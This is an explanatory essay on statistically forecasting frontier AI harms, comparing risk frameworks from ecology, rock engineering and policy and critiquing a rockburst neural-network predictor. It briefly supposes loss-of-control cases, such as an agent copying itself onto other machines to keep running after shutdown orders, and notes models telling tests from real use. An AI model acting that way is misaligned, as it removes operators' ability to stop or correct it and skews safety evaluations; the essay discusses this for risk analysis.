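# Forecasting the risks of frontier AI: when statistical prediction works and when precaution is needed

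## What a forecast of a risk needs

Forecasting the risks of frontier AI means estimating how often, how badly and how soon the most capable general-purpose AI systems will cause harm. Which systems count as frontier changes as more capable ones are developed. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. It also includes agents built on these models that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, using software tools, with little human intervention.

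This subject mainly concerns two kinds of harm, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write ten thousand scam emails, each fitted to its recipient. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot promptly stop or undo. For example, an agent that maintains a company's servers might copy itself onto machines elsewhere and keep running after the staff order it to shut down. Forecasters have little systematic data even on AI-written scams, which already happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such fraud well documented, but adds that systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited.

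### Hazard, exposure and base rate

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a cracked rock face above a mountain road, even if nothing ever falls from it. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, which for the rock face is naturally measured by the number of vehicles that passed beneath it. Probability is the chance that a rock strikes a vehicle over a stated number of passes, and severity is how bad the strike is. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the two. The base rate is how often the event has happened per unit of exposure, such as two strikes in ten million passes. Statistical prediction estimates the probability or size of future events from the pattern of comparable past ones. At this base rate, the estimate would be one strike in the next five million passes.

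The arithmetic is the same for a chatbot. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the probability of failure in each. Small probabilities matter because people query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, which produces one such output a day on average. Even with that average, the chance of at least one harmful output on a given day is only about 63%.

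Writers on AI use the word "forecast" for three kinds of estimate that need different evidence. Two of these are frequency forecasts, which give a rate, such as harmful answers per million queries, and severity forecasts, which give a size, such as the money that victims lose to AI-assisted fraud in a year. Severity is harder to estimate when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. Suppose 999 frauds cost $1,000 each and one costs $10 million. The mean loss is about $11,000, and the largest fraud accounts for nine-tenths of the money. An analyst whose sample misses that fraud will estimate the mean at $1,000.

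A capability forecast predicts a date, such as the year a model can first carry out a dangerous task unaided. Harm occurs only if someone then misuses the capability or the system malfunctions, and the safeguards also fail. Each capability arrives only once, so forecasters have no past arrivals to count and instead extend a trend in test results.

### Four conditions for predicting a frequency

To predict how often a harm will occur, an analyst needs comparable past events, a count of exposure, a stable process and a clearly defined outcome, and all four requirements are hard to meet for AI.

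An analyst has to judge which past events are comparable to the one she is forecasting. A phishing campaign from 2022, for example, may be a poor guide to one that an AI agent runs. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that an event's probability depends on how the analyst describes the event and which predictor she applies, so it is not a property of the event itself. If she groups a planned AI release with all software releases, she will get a very different probability of serious harm than if she groups it with the few models that might help someone make a biological weapon. She can test which grouping predicts better if she has a rich record of past cases, but without any record she can only choose by argument, and many analysts then speak of uncertainty rather than risk.

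A count of harms means little without a count of the opportunities for harm. In drug safety, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against calculating the frequency of a side effect from spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients submit voluntarily. Nobody knows what share of cases such reports capture. Even when a developer counts everything, the unit matters. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper on tests in which people attack a model to find its faults, takes an example from Anthropic's published description of its model Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 test prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of the prompts. These four cases give a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval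 from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and nobody can calculate the rate per response from the figures Anthropic published.

The process behind the record must also stay the same over the period being forecast. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which analysts built a predictor and those to which they apply it. In frontier AI, it arises when developers replace their models and when criminals change their methods once a defence works. Bengio and colleagues add that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, a problem geologists do not have when they measure a rock face.

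A failure rate can change with the definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* counts failures in three ways: harmful answers only; harmful answers and failures to refuse; and harmful answers, failures to refuse and gibberish. The same outputs therefore give three rates, and any projection to a million queries depends on which rate is used.

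Definitions of loss of control differ more widely. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives two. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a third definition, from the South Korean company NAVER, which reserves the term for severe disempowerment of the human species. An agent that ignored shutdown orders for an afternoon could count under the European definition but not under the other two. The base rate of loss of control can therefore be zero or above zero depending on the definition.

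These conditions also apply to more elaborate methods. Soft computing methods, such as neural networks, fuzzy logic and genetic algorithms, tolerate imprecise inputs and do not need a full theory of the process. Most soft computing predictors still learn their patterns from past cases.

### Calibration and the single event

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for her other percentages. Out of 200 events that she gave a 10% chance, for example, about 20 should happen. *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats this kind of overall agreement, across a long sequence of forecasts, as a minimal "sanity check". A forecaster who fails it is doing something wrong, but she may pass it and still know little. A weather service that announced the yearly average chance of rain every morning would pass, even though its forecasts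 wouldn't help anyone choose a dry day.

The check needs a sequence of outcomes, and some events happen at most once. If an expert gives a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this decade and none happens, that is consistent with her 10%, but also with 1% or 30%. If one does happen, she can fairly reply that she never called it impossible. Waiting longer helps little. If the true chance of some disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, the probability of a century without it is about 90%. If the true chance is ten times larger, that probability is still about 37%. A century without the disaster would therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only two and a half, and no AI system will stay the same for that long.

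According to *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022), data do not uniquely determine the probability of a single event, so an expert's forecast cannot be checked against a true probability. Two forecasters who disagree can still be compared over many rounds, because they cannot both be right. This comparison is not possible when people make only a few grave decisions. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* considers calibration too much to hope for over so few decisions, and suggests that more aversion to risk may be sensible there.

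A method's good record on ordinary cases does not show that it can forecast extreme events. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) points out that a method's 95% intervals can contain the outcome exactly 95% of the time while its probabilities for extreme events are badly wrong.

Very small probability estimates are also especially sensitive to errors in the reasoning behind them. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) observe that an expert's calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a calculation puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation contains a serious error. If the probability of catastrophe given such an error is one in a thousand, the possibility of error contributes one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Ord and colleagues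 used the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case.

### The rule of three

Often the record contains no harm at all. Statisticians have a simple rule for this, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, set out for surgeons, following a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Let p be the probability of harm in one trial. The chance that a single trial passes without harm is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all do so is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The largest p that still leaves a clean run a 5% chance solves

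(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The approximation is tolerable even in small samples. At n = 20 it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% in the largest series to 12% in the smallest.

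If an AI model has answered 3,000 test prompts without a harmful output, the rule puts the upper 95% bound on its harm rate at 1 in 1,000, which still allows 1,000 harmful outputs in a million queries. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many clean prompts, and Kaur puts the requirement at 29,956 for 1 in 10,000 and 299,572 for 1 in 100,000. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would answer all of them without a harmful output 59% of the time. Clean tests can be good evidence about more frequent harms, since 299 prompts are enough to bound the rate at 1 in 100.

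Analysts go wrong when they treat the upper bound as an estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper 95% bounds in later decisions to be conservative may backfire. It recommends that analysts put what they already know into a prior probability and work with the full range of uncertainty that remains after accounting for the data. That suits a surgeon who has evidence from similar operations, but with a new AI model, the prior is often what people disagree about.

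The independence assumption is also hard to meet. Test writers commonly produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one prompt safely will probably handle others from the same template safely. Kaur uses a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 prompts then provide roughly as much information as 880 independent ones, and the bound loosens from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 290.

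The rule fails if the trials do not resemble real use. If a model gives harmful answers only to requests in Portuguese, three million English prompts that produced no harmful answers would put no limit on the harm it does in Brazil. Kaur compared two well-known test sets with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the tests match what real attackers type, and Kaur knows of no large public collection that would. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends two questions about any claim of zero events that also apply here: how thorough was the search for harm, and how many cases did it cover, for how long?

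### Acting on a weak forecast

Decisions about AI often have to be made before anyone can meet these conditions. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Rules made too early may be useless and hard to remove, while waiting for proof may leave society open to serious harm. Precautionary management restricts an activity before anyone has proven its harm, often until its proponents show that it is safe enough. Adaptive management means acting in reversible steps, monitoring the results and adjusting in response.

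The World Internet Conference recommends something close to each approach, though it doesn't use either name. For harms that occur frequently and spread fast, it prioritizes prompt response and containment. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before release and to set capability thresholds in advance. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers safeguards already agreed on.

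## Frameworks that sort risks by data and understanding

Only some AI harms meet the conditions for predicting a frequency, so a forecaster has to work out what kind of problem she has before she picks a method. The economist Frank Knight offered an early guide in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), where he distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. An insurer that covers 100,000 similar houses does not know which of them will burn next year, but it can use long records of fires to set a premium that covers the losses. A firm that launches a product unlike any other has no such record for calculating the product's chance of failure. Knight thought the two situations so different that a measurable uncertainty was "not in effect an uncertainty at all", a remark that the science-policy researcher Andy Stirling quotes in *Keep it complex* (2010).

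Knight's line alone does not tell an analyst what to do with a problem on the unmeasurable side. Later schemes divide that side further.

### Holling's classification

The ecologist C. S. Holling worked on dams, fisheries and insect pests, where governments had to make decisions long before anyone had complete records. In *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, Holling (1978) classified such problems by how complex they are, how much good data exist, and how well people understand the causes. He complained that analysts often mistake data for understanding. In his example, engineers who send a spacecraft to the moon already have the law of gravitation and need only particulars such as the moon's mass and position. Without the law, they would need a great many observations.

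Holling then set complexity aside and used the other two axes to place the separate processes of one problem, the spruce budworm, an insect that devastates forests in New Brunswick, Canada. The processes fell into four regions, each of which required its own kind of model.

Holling's team had masses of data on how weather affected budworm survival but little idea of the mechanism. They could fit a statistical curve, but Holling considered it dangerous to extend such a curve to new conditions without a theory behind it. The data did not show, for example, whether bad weather favoured a different type of insect, which would change how later generations behaved.

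By contrast, the team had little data on predation by birds, which matters most when budworm are scarce and therefore hard to sample. But ecologists already knew the general mathematical form of predation, so the team needed only the highest and lowest plausible values of a few parameters for each class of bird. They could then run the model across those ranges to see how much predation changed the result.

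The team had both the data and the understanding to model parasites in detail. They could have done so, but they used one simple equation because more detail would not have matched the rest of the model.

Moth flight from one area to another was harder to model because the team had less data and did not know the form of the process. They wrote down two extreme hypotheses, one that moths drift at random with the weather and the other that they travel in dense groups in a definite direction, and compared both with the recorded spread of outbreaks. If there had been no such record, Holling would have treated the gap as a priority for research.

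Starfield and Cundall (1988), in *Towards a methodology for rock mechanics modelling*, applied the classification to the study of how rock deforms and breaks. They called its problems "data-limited" because engineers seldom know enough about a body of rock to model it unambiguously. Engineers therefore cannot use models of rock the way electrical or aerospace engineers use theirs.

ResFrac, which sells software for modelling underground fractures, summarises this version in *The Value of Subsurface Modeling*. Where data are good and understanding is poor, it recommends machine learning and other data-driven methods, and most soft computing belongs there too. Where both are good, engineers can judge a model by how accurately it predicts. In the two data-poor regions, they should also use a model to find out which measurements contradict one another, which assumptions an observation requires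 and which new data would be worth collecting.

ResFrac still expects useful forecasts from models in the data-poor regions. By contrast, Itasca's *Modeling Data-Limited Systems* (2019), a software manual that follows Starfield and Cundall, calls it futile to expect design figures, such as how far a tunnel wall will move, when the inputs are massively uncertain. It recommends using a simple model to see which mechanisms could occur, then doing short calculations on those. The manual warns against very large models because they may be as hard to understand as the real case.

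ResFrac supports its optimism with a competition that the Dutch research organisation TNO launched in 2008. Nine groups received ten years of production history from 30 wells, together with uncertain geological data, and planned the next 20 years. The best plan earned only 3% less than the organisers achieved with perfect information. This is good evidence that understanding can make up for patchy data. But the field was a computer model built on physics that the competitors already knew, so the result doesn't show how plans perform when they rest on a wrong understanding, which is a serious possibility with a new kind of AI system.

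### Stirling's matrix

Stirling classifies knowledge about a problem by how well people understand the possible outcomes and how well they understand the likelihood of each. This gives four states of knowledge, and he recommends different methods for each.

| | Well-known outcomes | Poorly known or disputed outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known likelihoods | Risk: accident statistics, probability calculations | Ambiguity: multicriteria mapping, interactive modelling, scenario workshops |
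| Poorly known likelihoods | Uncertainty: scenarios, sensitivity tests, decision rules such as least regret | Ignorance: reversible effects, flexible commitments, adaptable institutions, diverse approaches |

His examples of problems that suit risk methods include road and airline safety. He uses "uncertainty" in Knight's strict sense, meaning that analysts can list the outcomes but lack trustworthy probabilities for them. They can still compare optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, or look for the option with the least regret, which is the one whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest.

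Ambiguity arises when experts disagree about what counts as a harm or which options to compare. Better probabilities would not resolve these disagreements. In 1999 Stirling and his colleagues used multicriteria mapping to study leading science advisers' views on genetically modified crops. In this method, people score and weight the options, which shows how much the final ranking depends on how each person framed the choice.

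In a state of ignorance, people have not thought of some of the possible outcomes. Stirling's example is halogenated hydrocarbons, industrial chemicals that seemed inert and benign until scientists recognised that they were interfering with the ozone layer. A few dissenters had given early warnings, but no formal assessment had listed that harm as a possible risk.

Stirling's main complaint is that experts and officials treat all four states as if they were risk. His *Politics in the language of uncertainty* compares the safety models for nuclear reactors with the record. In the models, a given reactor has a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million years. After one meltdown at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, Stirling puts the observed rate at more than once in 4,000 reactor-years. With about 400 reactors in the world, that means a major release roughly every ten years,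 whereas the models implied one every 2,500 years or more. The comparison is crude, since four meltdowns are a small sample and the three at Fukushima had a common cause. Counting Fukushima once would halve the observed rate, but it would still be more than a hundred times the modelled one. The case fits Ord and colleagues' warning that the argument behind a tiny probability may contain errors.

In *Keep it complex*, Stirling also compares 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many of the studies report little or no uncertainty, yet their results differ by many orders of magnitude and together could support almost any ranking of the technologies. He wants advisers to present several reasonable interpretations and the assumptions behind each, as the Bank of England does when it publishes the contrasting recommendations of the people who set interest rates.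 Civil servants told him that such advice would be useless for making policy, although the minister concerned welcomed it. One minister's reaction is weak evidence that the approach works, and a regulator who receives several interpretations must still choose among them.

### Matching risks to strategies

*A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (Klinke and Renn, 2002) links types of risk to three strategies: risk-based, precaution-based and discourse-based. FoodNavigator's *Managing risk, the best approach for Europe?* (2003) reports Renn's examples of each. He recommended risk-based management for complex hazards that need a lot of modelling, such as infectious diseases and industrial plants that hold dangerous materials. He recommended precaution where uncertainty is high, as with new epidemics, BSE ("mad cow disease") and biotechnology in farming. For highly controversial matters,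 such as genetic engineering and implanting biochips in people, he recommended discourse, in which the parties debate what they are willing to accept. Renn also reserved routine management for mundane risks and prevention for outright danger.

His examples overlap, since a genetically modified crop is both farm biotechnology and genetic engineering. Its risks are uncertain and controversial, so it seems to need both precaution and discourse, and his examples do not show which should come first. Many AI risks are also both uncertain and controversial. In *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, Klinke and Renn (2006) later applied their scheme to risks that combine complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity with "ripple effects", which spread the harm well beyond the area where it began.

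### Where the schemes disagree

The schemes sort different things. Holling sorts the separate processes within a problem, such as predation and weather, into four regions. ResFrac sorts whole engineering problems into the same four regions, and Renn assigns whole risks to strategies. Stirling insists that uncertainty is a state of knowledge, so two groups of experts may place the same reactor in different cells. An analyst who sorts a whole problem may overlook that she has excellent records of one part and none of another.

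Holling gives understanding its own axis, whereas in Stirling's matrix a theory counts only as far as it helps people know the outcomes and their likelihoods. This difference matters most when the data are good and the understanding is poor. Suppose a company's chatbot has given harmful answers at a steady rate for a year, and nobody knows why. An analyst using Stirling's matrix could reasonably classify this as risk and project the rate forward. Holling would let her fit a curve to the data but would warn her against extending it to the next version of the chatbot, so his framework guards better against distribution shift.

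However, Holling's axes don't account for disputes about values. If half the public regards an AI-made parody of a politician as harmless satire and the other half sees it as an attack on an election, more data on parodies and a better theory of how they spread won't get the two halves to agree on how many harms occurred. Stirling would call this ambiguity, and Renn would recommend handling it through discourse.

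Renn and Stirling treat BSE differently. Renn lists it under high uncertainty and recommends precaution, while Stirling treats the slow recognition of its new transmission routes as a lesson about surprise. The difference matters because a regulator must at least suspect a particular harm before she can restrict an activity because of it. For harms that nobody has suspected, she can only favour reversible activities and avoid depending on a single technology.

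### Uncertainty that more data do not remove

Elmo and Adams (2026) argue in *Rock Engineering Knowledge and Radical Uncertainty* that more data do not always turn a poorly understood problem into a well understood one. They compare studying rock through boreholes to looking into a dark room through scattered pinholes. Each new hole reduces ordinary uncertainty, until further holes change little. Radical uncertainty, a term they take from John Kay and Mervyn King's 2020 book of the same name, concerns features that nobody has experienced and no theory predicts. A single observation of such a feature can overturn the whole picture, however many samples engineers already have.

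Elmo and Adams regard radical uncertainty as a property of complex geological systems rather than a limit of present knowledge. Their argument does not need such a strong claim. An unsuspected fault is in the rock whether or not anyone knows about it, but engineers have no reason to look for it. Stirling's view of uncertainty as a state of knowledge fits this case better. Both views lead to the same practical advice, because engineers cannot work out how much they have missed from the number of boreholes they have drilled.

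Their criticism of how engineers test models is easier to accept. Engineers use "calibration" differently from forecasters, to mean adjusting a model's parameters until it matches known observations. After a slope fails, they often adjust the strength of the rock in a model until it reproduces the collapse, then cite the match as validation. But validation requires correct predictions of independent observations. Elmo and Adams describe two models that match the same movement of rock, one by treating the whole mass as uniformly weakened and the other by letting blocks slip along particular fractures. Despite this match, the two models may give different predictions for the next excavation. An expensive physical model can also mislead if it rests on wrong assumptions, and they cite the one used before the 1963 Vajont Dam disaster as an example.

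This limits the advice in Itasca's manual that engineers may adjust a data-limited model to existing conditions and then use it "with some degree of confidence" to predict. The same limit applies to AI. An analyst could tune a model of cybercrime to reproduce the losses of the past five years and still have no evidence that it can predict losses once criminals use new tools.

### The Bayesian objection

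Many Bayesian statisticians would reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. They treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, which she can find by asking what bets she would accept. Suppose a forecaster would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if a major AI-aided cyberattack occurs this year. Her probability is then 10%, whether or not she has data on past attacks. On this view, anyone can assign a probability to any event she can describe.

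Rock engineers already work with probabilities of this sort. Elmo and Adams discuss guidelines for open-pit mines that allow the design of a bench, one of the steps in the pit wall, to have a 50% probability of failure. The figure reflects how little the engineers know, not a forecast that half the benches will collapse. They rely on monitoring to make up for what they don't know.

The usual reply is that two probabilities can be equal and still differ in how far new evidence would move them. Suppose one forecaster has seen 100 harmful outcomes in 1,000 comparable cases, and another has seen none of the cases but holds a vague opinion that she considers worth one harmful outcome in ten. Both put the chance of harm in the next case at 10%. In a standard Bayesian model of repeated trials, a forecaster whose initial opinion is worth h harms in m cases, and who then observes k harms in n new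 cases, revises her estimate to

(h + k) / (m + n).

If five of the next ten cases turn out harmful, the first forecaster's estimate rises to 105/1,010, or 10.4%, and the second's to 6/20, or 30%.

The difference affects what they should do. Suppose each would release a product only if the chance of harm were below 20%. Both now estimate it at 10%, so both would release it. A trial of ten cases could change the second forecaster's decision but almost certainly wouldn't change the first's. This gives the second forecaster, but not the first, a reason to run the trial and keep the release reversible. If neither could learn more or reverse the decision later, the same 10% estimate would give them the same expected loss.

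Bayesians can correctly answer that their method already covers this, because the second forecaster's full distribution of belief is wider than the first's. This counts against Knight's sharp line between risk and uncertainty, which look more like two ends of a scale. The distinction still matters in practice, because an analyst who reports only "10%" leaves out where her estimate falls on that scale.

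Bayesians still face two difficulties at the uncertain end. First, a few new cases will not settle the dispute over priors, here the priors over h and m. Second, they have to handle outcomes that nobody has thought of. A forecaster can reserve 5% for "something else", but to revise that figure by Bayes' rule she must know how probable each new observation would be if "something else" were true. She cannot work that out for a possibility she has not described. Stirling's category of ignorance therefore withstands the objection better than Knight's category of uncertainty.

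### Sorting four AI cases

Driverless-car collisions come closest to risk. Collisions are fairly easy to define, ordinary driving produces many of them, and companies can count collisions and miles driven. Understanding is weaker because engineers cannot fully explain why software that learned from examples makes a particular mistake. The case therefore falls in Holling's region of good data and poor understanding. Statistics work there as long as conditions stay the same, so a collision rate from a dry, sunny city is a poor guide to the rate in a snowy one.

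Some parts of this case are less well known. Fatal collisions are much rarer than minor ones, so estimating their rate takes far more miles of driving. Cars that run the same software can also fail together. A faulty update could cause hundreds of collisions in one day, and an analyst could not estimate the chance of this from the collision rate on ordinary days. More miles and uniform reporting would move the case further towards risk, but a major software change would move it back towards uncertainty until the new version had its own record.

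Deepfake fraud lies between risk and uncertainty. A deepfake is an AI-made imitation of a real person's face or voice, and a fraudster might use one to phone an accountant in her director's voice and ask for an urgent transfer. The outcome is clear enough, because someone loses money, and the method is an old confidence trick with a new tool, but the likelihoods are hard to estimate. Some victims never report the fraud, others never learn that the voice was artificial, and nobody has a full count of failed attempts, which an analyst needs to measure exposure. In Holling's terms, this is fair understanding with poor data, like predation on the budworm, so an analyst can set plausible upper and lower limits and work out the consequences of each.

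Ordinary data collection could narrow this gap. If banks reported every case in a standard form, including failed attempts and any evidence of AI use, analysts could estimate rates for common kinds of deepfake fraud. Those rates would go out of date as imitation became cheaper or as banks stopped accepting a voice as proof of identity. But no reporting scheme would remove the ambiguity about political deepfakes, because people disagree about which of them do harm.

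AI-aided cyberattack belongs more firmly under uncertainty. Security specialists have many records of attacks, but most describe attackers who had weaker AI tools or none, and attackers change their methods in response to defences. Understanding is better than the data, since specialists know the usual steps of an intrusion, and an analyst can use that knowledge to explore how AI might change the odds. If an attack needs three independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 80%, the attack succeeds 51% of the time, or 32% if defenders hold one step at 50%. These numbers are assumed and are not a forecast, but the example shows that it would be worth measuring which steps AI makes easier.

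Routine attacks would move towards risk if investigators consistently recorded whether and how attackers used AI, and if the tools changed slowly enough for the record to stay relevant. A sudden gain in what AI models can do would move them away from it. The largest attacks would remain uncertain even with good records of the small ones. An attack on a supplier that thousands of firms depend on could spread in the way Klinke and Renn describe for systemic risks, and losses from ordinary break-ins are little help in estimating its size.

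Loss of control is closest to ignorance. Its definition is disputed, and analysts have no well-tested theory of when an AI system will act against its operators' intentions. They can describe some outcomes, such as an agent that copies itself to avoid shutdown, but a system more capable than its operators in some respects might act in ways analysts have not imagined. Forecasters do put probabilities on loss of control, but one well-documented event could change them severalfold, as with the opinion worth only ten cases.

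The milder forms could move towards uncertainty, and perhaps further. Developers could agree on a definition, such as an agent that continues after a valid order to stop, and report every instance along with the number of hours that agents had run. Analysts could then calculate a rate for brief, contained failures. To extend that rate to severe failures, they would need to understand whether the same mechanism produces both, which more reports of contained failures would not show. The case would move much further if researchers could reliably identify what a model is trying to do and predict from this how it would behave in situations that no test had covered. Until then, analysts should use models as Holling did for the moths, by writing down rival hypotheses about how control might fail, working out what they would observe under each, and looking for observations that would distinguish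 them.

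## How well statistics and soft computing predict physical hazards

Physical hazards are a favourable case for prediction because rock, rivers and storms do not react to forecasts, and engineers have kept records of some of them for decades. If a method fails even on these hazards because cases are few or conditions have changed, it is unlikely to do better on the harms of AI.

Many recent predictors use soft computing, which in Holling's classification suits problems with good data and poor understanding. Their published scores are often high, but the reliability of those scores depends on how the researchers tested the predictor and how much the next case differs from those in the record.

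### Building a rockburst predictor

A rockburst is the sudden, violent failure of stressed rock, which throws fragments into a mine or tunnel. Digging shifts load onto the rock around the opening, and the rock stores energy like a compressed spring until it breaks. Engineers understand this general cause but cannot reliably calculate the breaking point for a particular tunnel, because faults, water, blasting and the order of digging all affect it.

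*Machine Learning Approaches for Long-term Rock Burst Prediction* (Pu, 2019) distinguishes long-term prediction from short-term warning. Long-term prediction rates how prone a site is to rockbursts while engineers are still designing the project. Short-term warning is meant to identify where and when a burst is about to happen during the work, for example from the tiny tremors that precede it. Predictors trained on tables of past cases usually make only long-term predictions.

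Kayembe and Ferentinou (2025), in *A datacentric long term rockburst intensity prediction for underground excavations*, built a predictor of rockburst intensity from 254 cases. The cases come from four earlier collections, which cover mines, tunnels and hydropower chambers in China, Norway, Japan and Sweden. Each case has an intensity grade (none, weak, moderate or strong) and six numbers: the stress around the opening, the rock's compressive strength, its tensile strength, the ratio of stress to compressive strength, the ratio of compressive to tensile strength, and an index of how much energy the rock can store and release.

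The researchers first rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1. The lowest stress in the collection was 2.6 megapascals and the highest was 167.2, so the average of about 55 became 0.32. Without this step, inputs with large numerical values would outweigh the others.

The rescaled numbers then enter a neural network. Each unit in its hidden layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum x through the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), whose value is always between 0 and 1. The output layer combines the hidden units' values into four scores, one for each grade. The network converts these to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, scores of 1 for none, 2 for weak, 3 for moderate and 0 for strong become 9%, 24%, 64% and 3%, so the prediction is "moderate".

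At the start, the weights are arbitrary, so the predictions are useless. Training software calculates the error on each case as the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct grade. In the example, the error is 0.44 if the rockburst was moderate and 1.44 if it was weak. The software adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total error, and repeats this many times.

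Kayembe and Ferentinou used 178 cases for training, 38 validation cases to decide when to stop, and another 38 for a final test. Training ended after 56 passes, when the error on the validation cases had failed to improve six times in a row.

The finished network correctly graded 92.7% of the training cases, 76.3% of the validation cases and 63.2% of the test cases (24 of 38). The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 85.8%, but that figure counts all 254 cases, including the 178 that the software used to set the weights. Only the 63.2% comes from cases that played no part in building the network.

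That is still better than always answering "moderate", which would be right about 39% of the time. It is also better than older rules of thumb, which scored between 20% and 51% in an earlier study that Kayembe and Ferentinou cite. But the test set has only 38 cases, so the 95% interval around the score is wide, from about 47% to 77%. A test set of that size would contain only about six strong rockbursts, the grade that matters most for safety.

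The researchers also tried smaller networks with fewer inputs.

| Inputs | Hidden units | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, two strengths, energy index | 20 | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| The same, plus stress ratio | 50 | 83.7% | 60.5% |
| The same, plus strength ratio | 80 | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| All six | 150 | 92.7% | 63.2% |

They chose the six-input network as the best because it had the highest accuracy over all 254 cases. On the 38 test cases, the smallest network got three more right. That lead could easily be luck, so it doesn't show that the small network is better. But the table also provides no evidence that the larger networks learned anything more about rockbursts.

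One reason to expect this is overfitting, in which a network fits the quirks of particular training cases as well as the pattern they share. The two ratios add no new information, since the network already has the numbers used to calculate them. If the largest network's 150 hidden units form one layer, it has about 1,650 adjustable weights and constants, more than nine for each training case, while the smallest network has 184. With that many, the largest network can easily overfit. The usual sign is a wide gap between training and test accuracy.

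The grades are another weakness. Kayembe and Ferentinou could not tell which criterion the original collectors had used to grade each case, and Pu devotes a chapter to rockburst records whose labels cannot be trusted. In related work, Kayembe and Ferentinou used software to regroup and relabel the cases by their measurements, after which prediction accuracy rose to 93.66%. Much of that gain is probably circular, because a network given the same measurements could easily recover the new labels, even if they didn't match what had happened in the tunnels.

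Higher scores than these are common in the field and need the same scrutiny. *Rockburst prediction using artificial intelligence techniques* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 study that reported 100% accuracy and checked its model on two real rockbursts. A model that is right only 22% of the time would get both right about one time in twenty. The paper also describes the usual seven-stage workflow, in which tuning comes after testing. If engineers tune a model on its test results and then report its accuracy on the same cases, those cases are no longer withheld from the model's development.

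### What a test score means at a new site

Even properly withheld test cases come from the same collections as the training cases, so Kayembe and Ferentinou's test measures how well the network would grade another case from a similar mix of mines and tunnels. But an engineer planning a new mine wants to know how well it would grade rock that may be unlike any in those collections.

A random split can hide this difference. If a collection holds ten cases from one tunnel, some will probably land in the training set and some in the test set, and a network can score well by recognising the tunnel. Withholding whole mines or tunnels from training would give a less biased estimate of accuracy at a new site, though a rough one with so few sites.

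The new site may also lie outside the range of the recorded cases. A stress of 200 megapascals would enter Kayembe and Ferentinou's network as 1.2, which is higher than any value in its training data, but the network would still output four probabilities. In *Can new technologies shake the empirical foundations of rock engineering?*, Elmo, Stead and colleagues give an example from a standard rating system for rock quality. That system is based on cases from shallower depths, so engineers could not trust an algorithm trained on them to rate rock a kilometre down. They would have no cases from that depth to check it against, and they would have to rely on drill cores, which crack further as they come out of the ground.

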